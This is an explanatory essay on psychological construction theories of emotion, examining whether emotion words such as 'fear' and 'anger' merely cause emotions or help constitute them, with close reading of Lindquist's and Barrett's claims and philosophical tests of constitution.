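# Do words cause emotions or help constitute them? Language in psychological construction theories of emotion

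## What do psychological constructionists think an emotion is made of?

Psychological construction is a family of theories which hold that the brain assembles each instance of emotion from general ingredients that also go into thoughts, memories and perceptions. Its proponents deny that anger, fear or joy are basic units of the mind. The idea is nearly as old as scientific psychology. Lindquist (2013) traces it to William James, who argued in 1884 that people create emotions when they make sense of feelings in their bodies, and to Wilhelm Wundt, who described emotions as mental "compounds". It lost influence several times in the twentieth century and was revived each time, often because researchers could not find the fixed bodily signature that a rival theory predicted.

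An influential modern version is the theory of constructed emotion, which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett first published in 2006 as the conceptual act theory. Kristen Lindquist, a psychologist who works within the same theory, has focused on language. She and her colleagues hold that words such as "anger" and "fear" not only report emotions but also help constitute them. "Constitute" could mean several things here, and interpreting the claim requires knowing what else constructionists think goes into an emotion.

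### The ingredients

Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, name three: affect, sensations from outside the body, and concept knowledge.

Affect is bodily feeling, described by how pleasant or unpleasant it is and how activated the person feels. It rests on interoception, the brain's sensing and representation of the body's internal state. Affect never switches off. According to Lindquist, a living creature is always in some affective state, even if a fairly neutral one, and many things that have nothing to do with emotion can shift it: an infection, a change in blood sugar, a change of posture. Events in the world shift it too, mostly through learned association, as when a child who has burned a hand comes to find fire unpleasant. What affect lacks is a subject. Feeling bad and keyed up is not yet fear or anger. West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026),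 in *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, treat affect as necessary for an emotion but not sufficient for one. (Barrett's most recent work departs from this picture a little, and treats pleasantness and activation as features that the brain computes while it interprets, so that they are no longer raw material.)

Sights, sounds, smells and other sensations from outside the body can change how a person feels, as when someone sees a long dark shape on a woodland path. They also provide the context the person uses to interpret that feeling.

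Concept knowledge is what a person knows about emotions. Most people know that fear goes with a pounding heart, sweaty palms and an urge to flee, and that snakes, cliffs and intruders bring it on. Other knowledge varies from person to person. Lindquist and colleagues write that some people know clowns, public humiliation and global warming to be frightening, and that one person may know that fear can lead to an attack while another knows that frightened people sometimes smile. People get some of this knowledge from others and some from their own past.

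Lindquist and colleagues use table salt to explain how the three combine. Salt is made of sodium, a metal, and chlorine, a gas, but has properties that neither element has. They argue that an emotion is likewise more than the sum of a body state, a scene and some knowledge, and that fear can't be found in any one of these alone. The comparison doesn't fit as well with how emotions vary, because every sample of pure sodium chloride has the same make-up, whereas constructionists expect one episode of fear to differ a good deal from the next. Lindquist herself finds a comparison with cooking most useful, since flour, water and salt can yield a croissant or a tart depending on what the cook does with them.

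### One heartbeat, two emotions

Lindquist and colleagues illustrate felt fear with a person walking through a dark alley at night. Her heart starts to race and her palms sweat. Her brain represents this change in her body, and she feels unpleasantly activated. So far, her state would fit fear, anger or the start of an illness. She also sees the dark and the narrow walls, and perhaps hears footsteps. Her brain then uses what she knows about fear, including earlier times her heart pounded in a threatening place, to interpret her racing heart. She is now afraid of whoever is behind her. The interpretation includes an expectation of harm and a readiness to run, which were not present in the heartbeat alone.

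Someone on a roller coaster may have the same racing heart, but she is surrounded by a track, a safety bar and shrieking strangers who chose to ride. The knowledge that best fits this situation concerns excitement, so she feels excited. Only the heartbeat is strictly the same in the two cases, because the rider probably finds her state pleasant and the walker does not, which means their affect differs too. Constructionists can accept this because they do not think a feeling must be complete before it is interpreted. On Lindquist's account, affect and concept knowledge continuously act on each other, each limiting what the other can become. Earlier constructionists usually described the interpretation as coming well after the bodily change, and any step-by-step description, including this one, makes Lindquist's account look more like theirs than it is. Barrett's current theory departs further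 from that order. On her theory, the brain begins by using past experience to predict what its sensations will mean, then corrects the prediction when incoming signals don't match.

West and colleagues describe a hiker who sees a brown object lying across the path. If the hiker's brain predicts a stick, nothing much happens. If it cannot settle what the object is, the hiker feels uneasy and alert and looks harder, which is affect without any particular emotion. If it predicts a snake, and the hiker associates snakes with fear, the result is fear. A herpetologist looking for specimens might make the same prediction and feel excited.

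People use the same ingredients to perceive emotion in someone else, but the sensations they interpret are of the other person's movements. Lindquist and colleagues use the roller coaster example to illustrate this. An onlooker sees a rider's wide eyes, gaping mouth and white knuckles, and uses knowledge about fear to perceive the rider as frightened.

### Category, concept and instance

These examples have used the word "fear" in several senses. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida complain that emotion researchers often write "an emotion" without saying whether they mean one event or a class of events, a habit they trace to James.

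An emotion instance is one particular episode, such as the walker's fright in the alley or the onlooker's perception of fright in the rider. An emotion category is a grouping of such episodes that members of a culture recognise, such as fear or anger. An emotion concept is what one mind knows about a category and uses to interpret sensations. The walker and the rider may share the category of fear, because they grew up in the same place, and still have different concepts of it, because one of them was once mugged. A claim about words can be true of one of the three and false of the others. (Usage in the field is not perfectly steady. Barrett and Lida also write "category" for the grouping that a single brain assembles for a single situation, which is closer to a concept in the sense given here.)

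Constructionists think emotion categories are real. Barrett (2014), in *The Conceptual Act Theory*, compares them with flowers and weeds. A violet exists whether or not anyone looks at it, but whether it is a flower or a weed depends on whether people want it there, not on its biology. Once people class it as a weed, they pull it up. On this view, anger is real in the same way that weeds are, because people who share the category agree to treat certain bodily states and actions as anger, and this agreement has consequences.

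### Why categories need something to hold them together

People can learn some categories largely by resemblance. Apples are round, crisp and about the right size for a hand, so someone who has seen a few can recognise the next. Constructionists think anger is different, because its instances do not share a bodily state, facial expression or pattern of brain activity by which people could group them.

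Their evidence comes mostly from reviews of many studies. Hoemann, Xu and Barrett (2019), in *Emotion Words, Emotion Concepts, and Emotional Development in Children*, cite a meta-analysis of heart rate, sweating and similar responses that found no pattern both consistent within an emotion category and specific to it. Adults often don't scowl when they are angry, and young children scowl when they cry, whatever the cause. Anger is also sometimes pleasant, and an angry person may want to remove an obstacle, win a negotiation or repair a relationship. Frye and Lindquist, in *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, compare two imaging studies that used similar methods to find the brain pattern for surprise. One located it in areas including the cingulate cortex and the thalamus, and the other in the auditory cortex, a motor area and the left insula.

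According to Lindquist's reading of the literature, bodily measures track affect fairly well, meaning whether a person feels good or bad and how activated they are. But the measures don't distinguish anger from fear, which are both unpleasant and activated.

This variation need not be random, and constructionists do not say it is. Barrett and Lida expect patterns within a given kind of situation. Rats that face a threat freeze if they are confined, avoid the place if they have room to move, and kick bedding at the threatening object or bite it if they cannot escape. Barrett and Lida reject a single summary pattern for "fear" across all these situations. They compare such a summary to the average American household of 2020, which had 2.53 members although no actual household did. Other theorists see the same variation as a family resemblance around a typical case, which would be enough to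 hold a category together on its own. The disagreement is therefore about degree. The more the instances of anger differ from one another, the more a learner needs some further reason to group them together.

### The word as glue

Lindquist and colleagues think the word is a large part of that further reason. They call emotion words the "glue" of a category. Being angry at a computer may neither look nor feel like being angry about an insult, and a person who went only by sensations would have little reason to group the two. But the people around her call both "anger", and this shared label links the episodes in memory, so she can use what she knows from each to interpret the next one. Lindquist and colleagues cite an earlier version of this idea from the psychologist William Hunt, who wrote in 1941 that the only universal element in emotional situations was the subjects' use of "a common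 term of report".

An emotion category has to separate episodes as well as group them. Frye and Lindquist describe a person who frowns, yells and feels her heart speed up when something blocks her goal, and who does exactly the same after a death. Because she has the category "anger", she can experience these as different emotions, although they match on the surface. She can also group the first episode with one in which somebody broke a rule. Constructionists don't suppose that she must say the word, or even think it, during the episode. Van Berkum's *A survey of emotion theories and their relevance to language research* quotes Lindquist and two co-authors as saying that the word supports the knowledge the person uses.

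The variety among instances of anger does not mean that a word must unite them. A shared purpose might partly do so. Hoemann and colleagues hold that the instances are similar in the goal they serve in a given situation, and that the word prompts people to look for this similarity. The glue hypothesis also began as an extrapolation from research on other kinds of category. In 2015 Lindquist and colleagues acknowledged that very little research had tested whether language supports the learning and use of emotion concepts in particular, and they based their case largely on studies of how words help people learn other categories.

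### What else is in the concept

Constructionists think re-enacted experience gives an emotion label its meaning. On a newer view called embodied cognition, thinking of something partly re-creates the brain states involved in perceiving it, feeling it or acting on it. Lindquist and colleagues favor this view over the once-common assumption that the mind stores concepts as abstract symbols, cut off from the senses. In their example, a person's concept of sadness may include the heavy, drained feeling of earlier sadness, the sights and sounds of the places where it happened, and particular losses, such as a death or a lost job. It also includes the more abstract idea that sadness is about loss, which the person may just have picked up from others.

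Some brain-imaging results fit this account. Lindquist and colleagues report that thinking about the word "convince" activates areas involved in understanding other minds, while "arithmetic" activates areas that handle number. Representations of fear draw on different networks depending on whether the threat is social or physical. In the imaging study *More than labels*, activity in the primary somatosensory areas, which register touch and other bodily sensation, carried information that distinguished one emotion word from another. If emotion concepts were purely abstract symbols, there would be no obvious reason for these areas to carry such information. However, a correlation of this kind cannot rule out that the bodily areas respond only after the person has understood the word, in which case their activity would accompany the concept without being part of it.

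Lindquist and colleagues describe an emotion concept as a combination of remembered bodily states, scenes, and actions, along with some general propositions and the sound of a word that ties them all together. They assign the word and the re-enacted experience to separate but closely connected brain systems.

### The contrast with basic emotion theory

The main rival to psychological construction is basic emotion theory, which holds that at least some emotions are inherited types. In the version that van Berkum summarises from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Daniel Cordaro, evolution gave humans distinct responses to recurring problems, such as fear in response to the threat of harm and anger in response to interference with something one is pursuing. Each basic emotion has its own universal signal and physiological pattern, and other primates have it too. Basic emotion theorists accept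 that learning and cultural rules about what to show produce variation, but they treat it as variation around an underlying type. On this view, a child who learns the word "fear" learns the name of a state she could already be in. Without the word, she would still feel fear but would lack one way of reporting it. Lindquist and colleagues think the word helps to build the knowledge without which her racing heart would be merely unpleasant. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) tried to reconcile the two theories. According to the constructionists' reply, *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, the proposal was that basic emotion theory would explain the state of the body and constructionism the feeling that arises from it. The reply rejected that division and called the two theories "intrinsically irreconcilable".

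## What is the difference between words causing an emotion and words constituting it?

Basic emotion theorists can agree that words affect emotions. A patient who reads in a letter that her tumour has come back may immediately feel terror, but nobody would say the letter is part of her terror. Lindquist and her colleagues make a stronger claim when they write that words help constitute emotions. How much stronger it is depends on what they think the words are part of, and on whether the emotion could exist without them.

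### Four views

In 2021, Lindquist and Ajay Satpute, a psychologist who studies the neuroscience of emotion, sorted the possible relations between words and emotions into four views. On the non-interactive view, words and emotions are separate, and a person uses words only to tell others about an emotion she has anyway. Lindquist (2021), in *Language and Emotion*, says that on this view language affects emotion only "after the fact".

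On the interactive view, words and emotions are distinct, but one can causally influence the other. A word might help a child learn what fear is, help an adult call that knowledge to mind, or push a vague feeling in one direction. Reisenzein and Junge (2011) give language a large causal role in how emotions arise. They also think human emotion requires a "language of thought", an inner code with a language-like structure. But such a code need not contain the words of English or any other spoken language, so requiring it doesn't make the word "fear" part of fear.

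On the constitutive view, words are part of what an emotion consists of. Lindquist, Gendron and Satpute pair putting "feelings into words" with putting "words into feelings" in the subtitle of *Language and emotion*, hinting at the contrast with merely reporting an emotion. On the deterministic view, words alone determine which emotions a speaker can have, much as a language determines what its speakers can think in the strongest version of the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis.

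Satpute and Lindquist compare the interactive and constitutive views with two of Aristotle's four kinds of cause. The efficient cause of a bronze statue is the sculptor who made it, and its material cause is the bronze. The statue can outlast the sculptor but not the bronze. They note that the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth found the same ambiguity in the claim that appraisals, a person's judgements about what a situation means for her, cause emotions. An appraisal could set off an emotion, as one pool ball sets another moving, or it could be an ingredient of the emotion, as Ellsworth thinks.

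The bronze example doesn't fit everything constructionists say about words. When Lindquist and colleagues call a word the glue of a category, they describe something that holds the material together. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle lists ways of putting material together, such as tying a bundle or gluing a book, and groups them with a thing's form. If words constitute emotions in that way, by organising the other ingredients, the constitutive view could be true even if a researcher couldn't find the word as a separate part of an episode of fear.

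### Parts, necessary parts and sufficient conditions

Flour is part of a cake, and so are the raisins in a fruit cake, although many cakes have no raisins. The oven isn't part of the cake, but the baker needed it. None of these is enough on its own to make a cake.

If words can be part of an emotion as raisins can be part of a cake, they might be part of some episodes of fear and missing from others. Fear in a baby who knows no words would show that words aren't a necessary part of fear, but they could still be part of many adults' fear. Even if researchers showed that nobody ever feels nostalgia without having a word for it, the word might only help cause the feeling, as an oven helps produce a cake without being part of it. Lindquist (2017) describes language as "necessary, but not sufficient", which rules out the deterministic reading but doesn't by itself settle whether language causes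 emotions or helps constitute them.

The deterministic reading treats words as sufficient for emotion only in people with working bodies and ordinary lives. It holds that differences in these people's vocabulary are enough to determine which emotions they can have.

Causes also differ from parts in their timing, since a part has to be present while the whole exists but a cause can be over before its effect begins. Suppose a child needs a word to learn a concept, but as an adult she could lose the word without losing any of the concept. Then the word helped cause the concept but isn't a necessary part of it.

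### What would the words be part of?

A constructionist who says that words constitute emotion could be talking about emotion concepts, emotion instances or emotion categories.

The claim about concepts is trivially true if a person's concept of anger is everything she knows about anger, since that includes the fact that English speakers call it "anger". The interesting claim is that without the word, her knowledge about insults and her knowledge about broken computers would no longer belong to one concept. Constructionists do not always claim this much. Lindquist and colleagues write that "concept knowledge supported by language" plays a constitutive role in emotions. Language could support this knowledge without being part of it, so someone could accept the sentence and still think that only the knowledge, and not the word, is part of the emotion. In *More than labels*, Lee and Satpute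 distinguish words from their meanings. They suggest that people routinely access emotion words when they perceive emotion, but add "or more precisely the semantic categories they connote", and a person could perhaps have the semantic category without the word.

The claim about instances is that a word is part of one particular episode. A constructionist might still distinguish between feeling an emotion and seeing it in someone else. According to the abstract of *Does Language Do More Than Communicate Emotion?*, words help constitute emotional perceptions "and perhaps even emotional experiences".

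In the essays of *Human Agency and Language* (1985), the philosopher Charles Taylor argues from the idea that an emotion is a sense of one's situation as mattering in some particular way. To feel ashamed is to experience something about oneself as shameful, and a person who had hot cheeks without that sense would only be flushed. This sense depends on how the person understands her situation. Finding new words for the situation changes her understanding, and because the emotion partly consists of that understanding, the emotion changes too. For example, a woman who feels vaguely guilty for leaving her parents' church may come to say that she did nothing wrong and resents their disappointment. Taylor would deny that she has simply discovered a resentment that was already fully formed. He would also deny that she could have given herself any feeling she liked by describing it, because people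 can describe their feelings badly or deceive themselves about them.

Taylor's argument makes a person's understanding part of her emotion, but it takes a further step to make words part of it. The woman might have reached the same understanding by remembering her mother's face at the door. If so, the words were one way of causing a change in something nonverbal, and a causal reading would cover the case. Taylor answers that language is the medium in which human beings have even their inarticulate emotions, with no wordless layer underneath. That is a much bolder claim than the one about the church, and the example doesn't establish it. The argument is also more convincing for shame or remorse than for fright at a falling branch, which takes very little self-understanding.

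The claim that words help constitute instances of emotion can also be based on how people use emotion words with each other. Parkinson, in *Cross-Cultural Calibration of Words and Emotions*, argues that people use these words to change how others relate to them and to what is happening. Someone who says "I'm angry with you" presses the other person to apologise, and a glare can do the same. If anger partly consists of such moves, the sentence may be as much a part of the anger as the glare is. This version of the claim doesn't require a word to be part of anyone's concept, but it covers only emotions that people voice, so it doesn't apply to the woman who walks down the dark alley in silence. Parkinson also points out that one word can describe an emotion, shape how people perceive it and influence a listener all at once, so more than one reading may hold in some cases.

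### Categories and collective agreement

For categories, "constitute" has another meaning, which comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Speech Acts* (1969) he distinguished rules that regulate something people could do anyway from rules that make a new activity possible. Table manners regulate eating, which people would do without them. The rules of chess are constitutive, because without them people could move the pieces but couldn't play chess. Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain printed piece of paper counts as money in the United States only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle thought people need language or some other symbols for this, since nothing in the paper itself shows that it is money.

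Barrett's comparison of anger with weeds rests on the same idea, which she had already applied to emotion in "Emotions Are Real" (2012). Once people count a scowl as anger, it has functions that it could not have through its physical nature alone, such as serving as a warning or as grounds for asking what is wrong. Barrett concludes that emotions are both socially constructed and biologically evident. Words matter here because people have to agree on a category whose instances vary a great deal. Gendron and Barrett (2018) see language as central to how two people's concepts come to match during an exchange.

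The comparison with money leaves some room for doubt about whether emotions need words. The philosopher Amie Thomasson pointed out that an economy can go through a recession even if nobody has the concept of one, because recessions follow from what people agree about money and prices. Anger might likewise arise from a community's rules about insults and debts before anyone had a name for it. The comparison also assumes that fear is like a banknote, which is money almost entirely because people accept it as money, and basic emotion theorists dispute this.

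Barrett's claim about the role of words in emotion categories doesn't entail that words are part of anyone's concept of anger or of any instance of it. In Searle's example, a banknote that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floor is still money, although nobody ever spends it or thinks about it. Similarly, a community's shared word could settle that a toddler's fit of rage counts as anger, even though the word is not part of the toddler's concept or of the fit itself.

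A claim about concepts also doesn't entail one about categories. A jeweller's concept of gold includes the word "gold", but things count as gold because of their atomic number. A basic emotion theorist can similarly say that the word "fear" is part of our concept of fear but isn't what makes something an instance of fear. The claim about concepts doesn't entail one about instances either. A word that is part of a concept is part of every instance only if the whole concept goes into each one, and constructionists think the brain uses whatever knowledge suits the situation. An instance of fear could therefore draw on the concept without the word.

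The claim about instances doesn't entail the others either. Someone might learn a new word during a quarrel, and the word might become part of what she feels that evening. If she has forgotten it by morning, it never became a lasting part of her concept. We also can't infer from her case whether agreement or biology holds a category together across a community.

### An unease that becomes dread

Suppose a man has felt uneasy on Sunday evenings since the autumn. His stomach is tight and he can't follow a film. His sister asks whether he is bored or feels guilty about something, and he says no to both. Then she asks, "Is it dread?" and he says yes. Over the next hour he thinks about Monday's meeting with a new manager, his stomach gets worse, and he starts writing an email to say he is ill.

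On the communicative reading, he was in dread before his sister spoke. She learned something from the word, and perhaps he did too, but he would have written the email anyway. It is hard to say exactly what the word described. Parkinson remarks that there is no obvious way to find out whether "Schadenfreude" names a specific feeling or just pleasure that arises when a disliked person suffers. Likewise, "dread" might name a distinct emotion or ordinary fear of something still some way off.

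On the causal reading, the word led him to look for something upcoming that he feared, and he thought of the meeting. After that, the word had no further role, and a photograph of the manager might have had the same effect. The word's influence could also have come much earlier. Perhaps it helped him learn as a boy to tell this kind of unease from others, and it played no part on the Sunday in question.

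If words constitute his concept of dread, then the word is part of what he knows, and losing it for good would make his knowledge of such evenings less precise. That doesn't settle what he was feeling before his sister said it. If words constitute the instance, then he was uneasy until she spoke and in dread afterwards, and the word or its meaning is part of his dread. Taylor would say, less sharply, that the unease itself became something more definite. If words constitute the category, his Sunday evenings count as dread because English speakers treat such states as dread, so he may have been in dread for weeks without knowing it, as with the banknote under the floor.

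On the deterministic reading, having the word "dread" is enough to make dread one of the emotions he can have, and a man whose language lacked the word could not have it. On a cruder version, each spoken word creates the emotion it names, but his answers to his sister count against that. He rejected "bored" and "guilty", so something about his state must have made those words fit badly. A defender of the communicative reading will say that this something was dread. Constructionists can instead say that his body, the time of week and his memories of work limited which interpretations would fit, but did not amount to dread by themselves. Both explanations predict what he said to his sister.

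### Why experiments struggle to separate the readings

Experiments that remove or supply an emotion word have difficulty showing whether the word is part of the emotion or only a cause of it. A cake fails without flour, which is an ingredient, and also without heat, which is not, so the failure alone doesn't show which kind of thing was missing. Similarly, if the man repeats "dread" thirty times, he may briefly lose his hold on its meaning, an effect psychologists call semantic satiation. If he then feels only uneasy, the experimenter may have removed part of his dread or something that was keeping it going. Supplying a word is no more informative, since adding either flour or heat changes a cake. Satpute and Lindquist themselves consider the evidence for the constitutive view only initial.

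The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for such cases in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), which he called mutual manipulability. A component's activity belongs to the mechanism behind what a larger system does if three conditions hold:

- the component is part of the system;
- some intervention on the component's activity changes what the system does;
- some intervention on what the system does changes the component's activity.

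In a standard example from research on spatial memory, damage to the hippocampus makes rats worse at finding their way through a maze, and putting a rat to work in a maze changes activity in its hippocampus. Influence in both directions is meant to be a sign of constitution, because ordinary causation usually runs in one direction.

To apply this to words, a researcher would first disrupt a word's meaning and see whether fear changes. She would then frighten people, without mentioning emotions, and see whether the brain activity that carries the word's meaning changes. Positive results in both directions would fit constitution, but they would also fit a loop in which fear brings the word to mind and the word then feeds the fear. The condition that the component be part of the system distinguishes constitution from such a loop, but the dispute is over whether this brain activity is part of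 a person's fear at all.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter raised a deeper objection in 2016. Craver relies on a strict notion of intervention, in which an intervention on one thing affects a second thing only through the first. To test whether a change in fear changes its parts, someone would have to alter the fear and affect the parts only through that change. But an episode of fear is just its parts working together, so anything that alters the fear also alters at least one part directly. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed", as when a thick finger presses two piano keys at once.

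Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich reworked the idea in 2021. On their account, an experimenter who puts a rat in a maze starts the process at its input and checks whether the component's activity lies on the causal path between input and output. She does not intervene on the whole mechanism from above. For fear, the question is whether activity that carries the word's meaning lies between the dark alley and the urge to run. Researchers could test that, but the activity would also lie there if the word merely triggered the fear. To rule this out, they would already have to know where on the path the fear begins.

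Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa had made a similar complaint in a debate about memory. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook has some of his beliefs in the notebook. Adams and Aizawa replied that the man and his notebook are coupled, in that each reliably affects the other, but that coupling doesn't make the notebook part of his mind. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room and controls the heating in turn, but the bending doesn't extend into the room. Adams and Aizawa wanted an independent account of what makes a process cognitive before anyone counted notebooks as part of the mind.

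The same demand applies to emotion. Word meanings and bodily feeling may continually influence each other without either being part of the other. Constructionists explain what makes a process emotional by saying that affect becomes an emotion when the brain interprets it with concept knowledge. On that account, whatever does the interpreting is part of the emotion, including words if they do some of it. A basic emotion theorist who identifies fear with an inherited response to threat will regard the same brain activity as outside the emotion. The argument over constitution is therefore partly about what an emotion is, and measuring the influence of words will not settle that alone. Don Ross and James Ladyman went further in reply to Adams and Aizawa, and argued that mature sciences manage without a sharp line between causes and constituents. If they are right, it is better to ask what words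 do in an episode of fear, and when.

### Observations that would favour each reading

Some observations could still help decide between the two readings, such as whether a specific emotion can arise without words and whether it persists when a word's meaning becomes unavailable. If a photograph of the manager could produce the man's full dread while the word's meaning was unavailable to him, the word would not be a necessary part of dread. If the word only triggered his dread, the dread could continue after the word's meaning became unavailable. If his dread instead faded to unease each time this happened, it would depend on the word throughout, but the word might still be a sustaining cause, as a freezer is for ice. The constitutive reading would gain the most support if, in addition, the activity that distinguished his dread from other unpleasant states turned out to be the same activity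 that carries the word's meaning.

| Reading | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Communicative | Supplying or blocking a word changes what people report, but not their bodily responses, their behaviour or how they match faces without words. |
| Causal, through learning | Children need the word to form the concept, but adults who lose the word keep the concept and have the same emotions as before. |
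| Causal, through access or shaping | Blocking the word weakens or blurs an emotion, and a picture or a remembered scene fully restores it while the word stays blocked. |
| Constitutive of concepts | Lasting loss of the word breaks the links between varied episodes, even in tasks that need no words, and other cues do not repair them. |
| Constitutive of instances | A specific emotion lapses into mere affect whenever the word's meaning is unavailable, no wordless route produces it, and the activity that distinguishes it also carries the word's meaning. |
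| Constitutive of categories | When a community changes how it uses a word, it also changes which episodes count as the emotion and what follows from them, and researchers find no bodily or behavioural boundary that stayed put. |
| Deterministic | Vocabulary alone predicts which emotions people can have, whatever their bodies, upbringing and circumstances. |

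## Which reading do the constructionists themselves defend?

Constructionists disagree about what words do, and Lindquist, who has written about it most, has put her own view in several ways. One of her earliest statements, in *Language is Powerful* (2009), is also her strongest. She was replying to the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who had warned psychologists against treating English words such as "sadness" as names for universal human states. Wierzbicka proposed restating the meaning of each emotion word in terms that all languages share. For example, a Greek Gospel describes Jesus as *perilypos* where an English one has "sorrowful", and a paraphrase in simple universal words would show what the two have in common. Lindquist objected that this treats language as icing that can be scraped off a cake. She wrote that "Language constitutes emotion" and compared it to the flour, arguing that a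 state without language is not an emotion, just as something made without flour or eggs is not a cake.

In this comparison, the cake can't be made without flour, and the flour can't be taken out once the cake is baked. Lindquist makes both claims about language, so in 2009 she defended the constitutive reading of emotion instances, in which language is a necessary part of them. She accepted that, if this is true, speakers of different languages should differ in what they feel in ways that no translation removes, and should feel alike where their vocabularies overlap. When another car cuts in, for example, a driver who knows the words "irritation" and "outrage" might feel something different from a driver who knows only "anger".

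However, the recipe that Lindquist gives in the same commentary doesn't include language. She lists two ingredients, affect and conceptual knowledge of emotion, and says that language "grounds" the knowledge. The flour in her comparison is therefore the knowledge. Language would also be an ingredient if it were part of that knowledge, but it might instead be like the mill, which the baker depends on but doesn't put in the cake. Lindquist doesn't say why language should be the flour and not the mill. She also conceded that nobody had yet explicitly tested whether language shapes an emotion as it is being felt.

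### Lindquist after 2009

Lindquist and Gendron (2013), in *What's in a Word?*, narrowed the claim to perceiving emotion in other people. They held that language helps constitute such perception because words "ground" instances that otherwise have little in common, which is the glue hypothesis. They suggested that an observer can see anger in a frown at a coworker, a pout over a parking ticket and a smile at a misbehaving child because one word links the cases.

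Their reason supports a claim about how an observer's concept of anger holds together, but they draw a conclusion about what she sees in a particular face. She might have needed the word years ago to assemble the concept and now see anger in a scowl by using the concept alone. Lindquist and Gendron partly address this by adding that emotion words are implicitly available to healthy adults at all times. The word would then be present whenever an adult looks at a face, but that wouldn't show that it is part of the perception, because anything influencing the perception at that moment would also have to be present.

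Their argument shows what they meant by "constitutive". They wrote that if language had only a superficial role in seeing emotion, it should change activity only in the brain areas that retrieve words, and they cited studies that found changes in visual areas. This is a good argument against the communicative reading, but it doesn't favour the constitutive reading over the causal one, because a word that merely influenced vision would also change activity in visual areas. Lindquist's writing from these years nearly always contrasts "constitutive" with labelling an emotion "after the fact", and when that is the only alternative, any influence that comes early enough looks like constitution.

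Lindquist published two papers on the subject in 2015, and they differ in how much of emotion they say language helps constitute. In the longer paper, Lindquist and colleagues call language a fundamental element that is constitutive of both felt and perceived emotion. In the shorter one, Lindquist, Satpute and Gendron write that words help constitute perceptions and "perhaps even" experiences. They hedge because of the evidence, not the theory. Researchers had mostly studied faces, since a picture is easier to control than the sensations in someone's body, but the model uses the same mechanism for both. Readers who already accept the model can therefore drop the "perhaps", but a claim that rests on the experiments needs it, including in the longer paper. The shorter paper also rejects the extreme deterministic reading, on which language determines all experience.

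In the longer paper, Lindquist and colleagues say that language "supports" concept knowledge, "scaffolds" it and, as glue, binds it. Builders remove scaffolding once a wall can stand, so "scaffolds" suggests that words help cause concepts. But a chair still needs its glue after it is built, so the glue metaphor suggests that concepts go on needing words.

In the same paper, Lindquist and colleagues write that the brain's linguistic system is "separate from, but integrally tied to" the system that represents embodied concepts. They present this as an assumption of embodied theories of meaning, and they build on it. This seems to count against the constitutive reading, because if the systems are separate, words would seem to be outside concepts and able only to influence them. But separate things can be parts of the same larger thing, just as a song for voice and piano needs two separate performers.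 Whether a word is part of a concept depends on what "concept" covers. The word "sadness" is outside the concept of sadness if that concept is only a store of remembered feelings, scenes and actions, but it may be inside if the concept also includes whatever unites them into one store.

Lindquist and colleagues use both causal and constitutive language. They say that abstract concepts may "benefit" from an association with the sound of a word, which treats the word as separate from the concept. Near the end they describe emotion terms such as "happiness" and "fear" as themselves being abstract concepts, which makes the word and the concept the same thing. Between these passages they adopt an idea from the psychologist Gary Lupyan, that the linguistic and conceptual systems become entwined as a child develops, so that activating a concept tends to activate its label and vice versa. This easily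 fits the causal reading, because it describes two things affecting each other, and "tends to" allows for the concept being active when the label isn't.

Two years later, in 2017, Lindquist returned to the stronger claim, writing that emotion words, "and the concepts that they name", are critical ingredients in emotion, and that language is essential for turning vague pleasure or displeasure into a specific state such as anger. She added that affect needs no language, so babies and other animals can have it. It should follow that a baby who knows no words has no specific emotions. But Lindquist concludes only that the emotions of babies, young children and animals are "likely quite different" from those of adults, and someone who thinks that words only help to shape emotions could agree with that. In the same review, she wrote that the field still lacked clear causal evidence, and she suggested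 using magnetic stimulation to briefly switch language areas of the brain on or off. Such a study could show that emotion depends on language, but the result would also fit the causal reading.

In 2021 Satpute and Lindquist separated the interactive view from the constitutive one. They concluded that the neuroscience fits both views better than it fits the alternatives, with "initial evidence suggestive of a constitutive view". This conclusion favours the strong claim, but it is much more guarded than the sentence about flour. The evidence they reviewed concerns brain regions that process word meanings, and such regions might hold knowledge that people can also reach through a picture or a memory.

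That year Lindquist also asked readers of a special journal issue on language and emotion whether language is separate from emotional states and merely interacts with them, or whether "the semantic representations supported by language" help constitute those states. She presents these as alternatives, but both could be true. The knowledge that language supports could be part of fear even if language itself is separate from fear and merely interacts with it. Showing that word meanings are part of fear would therefore confirm the second possibility without ruling out the first.

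In a later chapter, Frye and Lindquist write that language has a "mechanistic role". They say that children learn emotion concepts through language, and that these concepts "seed" the brain's predictions for the rest of their lives. In their account, the default mode network, a group of connected brain regions involved in memory and abstract knowledge, starts a prediction, such as that the current situation is an instance of fear. Signals then go to the regions that control the heart and other organs and to those that handle movement and sensation, which prepare for what should come next. If the prediction is wrong, error signals travel back, and enough errors of the same kind will change the concept. For example, a runner who keeps mistaking sticks for snakes may come to expect fewer snakes.

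No step in this loop requires a word. Frye and Lindquist say that words help the brain acquire, organise and update the knowledge it uses to predict, and that to the extent that they do, language is "a core part of emotion construction". But words could help construct an emotion without being part of it, just as a bricklayer helps build a house without being part of the house. Frye and Lindquist's account of learning is therefore causal. They don't limit the role of words to childhood, since they also cite studies in which adults' access to emotion words changed what they felt or saw, but those effects could be causal too.

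They have also changed their account of what binds unlike instances of anger together. In 2013 it was the word "anger". Frye and Lindquist cite the 2013 article for the hypothesis that "concept knowledge binds" the instances, then add that language is crucial for representing categories of this kind. Elsewhere in the chapter, they write that language "facilitates" the human brain's way of making categories. If language only facilitates this process, the brain could still make categories without it, though less easily.

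The claims in these texts do not steadily weaken over time. The 2017 review makes a stronger claim than the hedged one of 2015, and Lindquist has not withdrawn the cake analogy. But the strong sentences mostly have "language" or "words" as their subject, while the explanations of how emotion works mostly have "concept knowledge". Whether she has one position or two depends on whether these terms are interchangeable.

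### Words, language or concept knowledge?

One way to find out which reading the constructionists defend is to take the 2009 claim that a state without language is not an emotion and replace "language" with each of the other terms in turn.

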